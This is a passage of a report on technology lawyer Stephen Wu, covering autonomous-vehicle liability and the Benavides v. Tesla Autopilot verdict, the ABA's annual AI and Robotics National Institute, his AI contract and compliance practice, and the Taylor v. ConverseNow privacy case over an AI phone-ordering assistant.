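Calo's proposal would do little to help the makers Wu had in mind. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian has failed at the job its maker sold it to do, and its user hasn't put it to an unexpected purpose. The swerving car comes closer to Calo's second idea, since it injures one person while protecting others. But Calo contrasted robots with cars, which he thought were understood well enough for makers to be liable when an airbag causes needless injury. An autonomous car is both a robot and a car, and he didn't say in 2009 which rule should apply to it.

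In about 2014, John Villasenor wrote for Brookings, a Washington research institute, that broad protection from liability was unnecessary. He argued that courts had spent half a century applying product liability law to new technology, and that the prospect of liability gives makers a strong reason to build safe cars. He made narrow exceptions. For example, he thought a carmaker should not be liable for defects in an automation system that another company had installed after the sale.

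For most accidents, Wu's position is close to Villasenor's. Wu told manufacturers to manage the law as it stood, and asked for a new statute only to protect a deliberate ethical choice. He fears juries more than Villasenor does. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, agreed with Wu about juries, concluding from earlier vehicle cases that manufacturers were right to be concerned.

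### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury provided the best test so far of Wu's forecast. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone, and while he bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

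Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Insurance Journal (2026). They awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by defence lawyers at WSHB, describes the verdict as the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The result fits Wu's forecast in several ways. The jury put most of the blame on the driver but still ordered the manufacturer to pay punitive damages of nearly five times the compensation. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) warns the company that its "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. The case also depended on how the car and driver divided the work, which Wu had listed among the likely sources of defects. Techdirt's *Elon Says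 Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accuses Tesla of trying to hide crash data from the court.

However, the size of the award doesn't prove that the jurors were angry, and a single verdict is weak evidence about juries in general. Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. *Benavides* is also an imperfect test of Wu's predictions about self-driving cars, because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that the driver is supposed to supervise.

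Later cases have ended in settlements instead of verdicts. Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash involving its Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). It then settled another over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck, avoiding a jury trial over Elon Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). Fear of another verdict like the one in Miami would explain both decisions, though companies settle for many reasons.

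A Florida senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and restricted punitive damages against them, but it stalled in committee in March 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The bill offered much broader protection than Wu had proposed for ethical choices.

The trial judge refused to set the *Benavides* verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July 2026 the Chamber and other business groups urged the court not to impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Wu had warned manufacturers that jurors expect more than the industry standard, whatever the law requires. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award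 Against Tesla* (2026) argues separately that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the jury's figures, that limit would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million.

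## AI practice and the ABA's annual AI and robotics course, 2019-2026

In January 2020, lawyers met for two days at Santa Clara University's law school to discuss the legal problems of AI and robots. The meeting became an annual ABA course, the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute, and Wu was chairing it by 2021. His practice came to include AI contracts, compliance work and, apparently, a privacy lawsuit over a system that takes pizza orders by phone.

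### The National Institute

The ABA uses the term "national institute" for a course. Lawyers take such courses partly to earn the continuing education credits that most states require, and the 2022 edition was worth eight hours of credit, according to InEvent's *AI and Robotics 2022*. The organisers also hoped to attract company managers, regulators, judges and students. They offered an introduction to the technology, news of legislation, and advice on serving companies that develop or buy AI and robots.

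A committee plans the programme and asks other people for ideas. In *Open Forum*, a Meetup invitation before the October 2021 course, Wu asked members of the group Information Security and the Law which issues in AI and robotics they thought most pressing. The only topic he named in advance was the overlap between AI and cybersecurity. He remained active in security himself, and spoke at the RSA Conference in 2017 and February 2020, according to its profile *Stephen Wu*. The organisers planned a similar forum for the 2025 course, when they had ten hours of sessions to fill and wanted suggestions for keynote speakers, according to Meetup (2025).

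The course's topics have changed a good deal. In January 2020 they included liability for autonomous vehicles, AI in medicine, finance and the workplace, and "the ethics of robolawyering", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute* (2020). Robotics 24/7's *The American Bar Association Will Host a Virtual Event Focused on AI* (2022) reported a programme ranging from machine learning to the metaverse and lab-grown brains. That year's speakers included Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Gary Marchant, who had agreed with Wu that carmakers were right to worry about juries.

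ChatGPT appeared about seven weeks after the 2022 course. In 2023 the organisers turned to deepfakes, fraud and lawyers' own use of generative AI, according to Santa Clara Law's *ABA AI & Robotics 2023*. The 2024 course was the first to offer a choice of two tracks, one on intellectual property and the other on data protection, as Santa Clara Law's *ABA AI & Robotics 2024* announced. The ABA's Intellectual Property Law Section helped to run it. The 2025 tracks were intellectual property and "AI in Practice". The subjects that provoked the most discussion that year were generative AI, copyright, licensing, risk management and legal ethics, according to Santa Clara Law's *HTLI Hosts the 7th Annual ABA AI and Robotics Institute on Campus* (2025), and none of these is particularly about robots.

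CRA, a consulting firm that sponsored the 2026 course, called it the eighth. CRA's *ABA 2026 Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute* advertised an exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the intellectual property disputes they might cause. Alston & Bird's *2026 Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute* (2026) listed Kimberly Peretti, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime who had also spoken in 2022, as a speaker.

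The dates of the editions are as follows:

| Edition | Dates | Place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (probably) | 9-10 January 2020 | Santa Clara | Greenberg Traurig |
| Second | probably October 2020 | unknown | inferred from the numbering |
| Third | October 2021 | unknown | Wu |
| Fourth | 10-11 October 2022 | online | Robotics 24/7 |
| Fifth | 9-10 October 2023 | Santa Clara | Santa Clara Law |
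| Sixth | 14-15 October 2024 | Santa Clara | Santa Clara Law |
| Seventh | 13-14 October 2025 | Santa Clara | Meetup |
| Eighth | 12-13 October 2026 (as announced) | Santa Clara | CRA |

The date of the first course is uncertain. Ruth Hill Bro, a former chair of the SciTech Section, joined the planning committee in 2019, which is consistent with a first edition in January 2020. If the October 2021 course was the third, the second must have taken place between those dates, possibly in October 2020, since Wu described the course as an October event.

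The only evidence for 2026 is advance notices, including one from the American Bar Association (ABA). They show that the ABA planned an eighth edition, and nothing suggests that it was cancelled. It is less clear whether Wu was still in charge. He signed a notice as chair in December 2023, but the profiles from the RSA Conference and Santa Clara Law (*Stephen Wu*) that call him chair rather than former chair are undated.

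### The ABA task force

Wu signed that December notice, posted on Meetup, with a second title, advisory committee member of the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence. Mary Smith, the ABA's president, had made the task force one of her main projects for the year. The notice invited lawyers to an online meeting about the task force's purpose, its subgroups and what it expected to produce.

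The speakers were Lucy Thomson, who chaired the task force, and Laura Possessky, one of its vice-chairs. Like Wu, both had chaired the SciTech Section. Thomson had helped write the ABA's 2023 policy resolution on AI, which called for human oversight, accountability and transparency. When the Section formed its AI and Robotics Committee in 2007, only a few specialists worked on the subject. Sixteen years later, the ABA's president had taken it up and chosen leaders from the Section. Wu's advisory post puts him in that group, but it doesn't show how much he contributed to the task force's work.

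### What the practice involves

*Artificial Intelligence*, from the legal directory Chambers, describes Silicon Valley Law Group's AI work and names Wu as a key contact. The firm advises on complying with AI laws, writes governance policies, carries out impact assessments and handles the risks of bringing AI into the workplace.

Chambers' one named example is a contract negotiation in which the firm represented CleverTap, whose software helps companies communicate with their customers online. CleverTap's service agreement with PepsiCo included terms for AI services. Those terms are private, but the parties to such contracts usually dispute whether the supplier can train its models on the customer's data, who owns what the system produces, and who pays if it is wrong or infringes a copyright. The supplier's lawyer normally wants broad rights over the data and a low cap on liability, and the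 customer's lawyer wants the opposite. VeriSign set a similar cap for people who had never heard of its practice statement. A court is much more likely to enforce a limit agreed between CleverTap and PepsiCo, because PepsiCo has lawyers to bargain for it.

Lawyers still disagree about how much new contract language AI requires. Lisa Lifshitz, a Canadian technology lawyer, was due to discuss the question on a panel at the 2025 Institute, according to Mondaq.

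An impact assessment is a written study of what an AI system will do, whom it could harm and how the company will prevent the harm. For example, if a company wants software to rank job applicants, its lawyer would ask what data the software learned from, whether it rejects qualified people from some groups more often than others, and whether a person reviews the results. The company might then change the system or decide not to use it. Wu had recommended a very similar exercise, called risk analysis, to carmakers. In both cases, the written record may later become evidence in court.

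A compliance programme puts legal requirements into practice through policies, staff training, and someone responsible for checking that people follow them. Wu's compliance work overlaps with his privacy work. AIPLA says he advises on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's two main consumer privacy acts, which apply to personal data whether or not an AI system processes it. He also acts as outside general counsel for young companies, doing the work of an in-house lawyer for firms too small to employ one.

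AI is probably only part of this practice. Law360's *Stephen S. Wu (San Jose, CA)* links him to nine court cases, including ordinary Silicon Valley disputes such as a trade secrets suit by Apple against Rivos and a patent suit against Kollective Technology. The latest case, *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, is about AI.

### Taylor v. ConverseNow

Law360 doesn't say which side Wu represents. His profile on the 2022 Institute's website says he defends clients in technology litigation, so ConverseNow is the more likely client, but that is only a guess.

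ConverseNow sells an AI voice assistant that answers the phone and takes orders for more than a thousand restaurants across 43 states. It has advertised that the assistant learns from "millions of live conversations each month". Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She ordered a pizza and gave her name, address and card details. According to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), she believed she was speaking to a Domino's employee. She alleged that ConverseNow had rerouted the call to its own servers and recorded it without her knowledge.

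Taylor sued only ConverseNow, on behalf of herself and other callers, on 30 January 2025 in the federal trial court for Northern California. A day earlier, Daniel Padilla had dropped a similar suit in Michigan against Domino's and ConverseNow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Drops Domino's Suit Over Use of Phone Calls to Train AI* (2025).

The California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids an outsider to listen in on a call without the consent of everyone on it. A party to the call cannot break this rule, because people know that the person they are talking to can hear them. Judge Susan Illston's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) begins with two old cases. In one, a man taped his own phone conversation, and the court found no violation. In the other, a woman had a friend secretly listen to a call with her ex-husband,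 and California's highest court held that he could sue the friend. ConverseNow argued that it was like the tape recorder, a tool that Domino's used, while Taylor argued that it was more like the friend.

Courts disagree about how to classify companies like this. Some treat a software supplier as an extension of its client if it only records and stores data for the client's use. Others ask whether the supplier is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes. Illston took the second approach. According to its privacy policy, ConverseNow used customers' information to improve its products and advertising, which goes beyond recording and storing data for a client.

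ConverseNow also argued that Taylor could not have expected the call to be confidential, since "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston called the remark flippant. Taylor objected to the recording of her personal and financial details, and other judges had already held that callers might reasonably expect those to stay private.

On 11 August 2025 Illston refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling let Taylor continue but did not find that ConverseNow had broken the law. *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (MLex, 5 June 2026) reported that the company had agreed to settle.

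The ruling still matters to anyone drafting an AI contract. Illston cited a case against Salesforce, which supplies chat software. The judge in that case first found the complaint inadequate because the plaintiff had not shown that Salesforce could use the chats for anything except serving its client, but let the claim proceed after the plaintiff added details about how Salesforce trained AI models on the chats. A supplier that gives up the right to train on its clients' calls should therefore be safer, but it also loses the material that would improve its product.

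However, a contract between the supplier and the restaurant is not consent from the caller. Someone ordering a pizza is unlikely to have read ConverseNow's privacy policy.

### Wu's views on AI risk

Wu's most direct statement about the dangers of AI comes from a notice he probably wrote for a lunchtime talk at Santa Clara Law. According to the notice, AI systems did not pose "an existential threat to the human race today", but "the potential for ...".

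Wu probably gave the talk between 2017 and 2019, well before ChatGPT was released. The notice gives the date as 6 November but omits the year. It calls him a shareholder in Silicon Valley Law Group, and he was still "of counsel" in August 2016. A law school lunch on 6 November 2016 is unlikely because that was a Sunday. The notice also doesn't mention the National Institute, which his later profiles usually do.

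The rest of the notice is practical. Wu expected robots and AI systems to work beside people, watch over children and the elderly, and guard buildings and computer networks. He promised to cover the legal issues from a system's design to its decommissioning, and to finish with ways of reducing the risks. He was probably thinking of harm that leads to an injury claim or a regulator's fine. Still, the word "today" is a lawyer's qualification, and in 2010 he had speculated that robots might one day be more intelligent than people.

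In a 2019 interview he said that health privacy rules cover surgical robots and AI systems even though they do not name them. A hospital that buys a surgical robot should therefore secure the patient data it collects without waiting for a robot privacy law. He took a similar view of product liability. *Taylor* gives this approach some support, since the statute Illston applied to an AI voice assistant still refers to telegraph wires. But her ruling also shows the drawback of relying on old law, because judges had to compare the assistant to either a tape recorder or an eavesdropping friend, and it is not much like either.

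No public statement by Wu from 2025 or 2026 on generative AI, AI agents or the new state AI laws seems to be available, so it is uncertain whether he still regards the existential threat as a future one. The Institute's programmes are poor evidence of his views, since a committee chooses the topics and the speakers give their own opinions.
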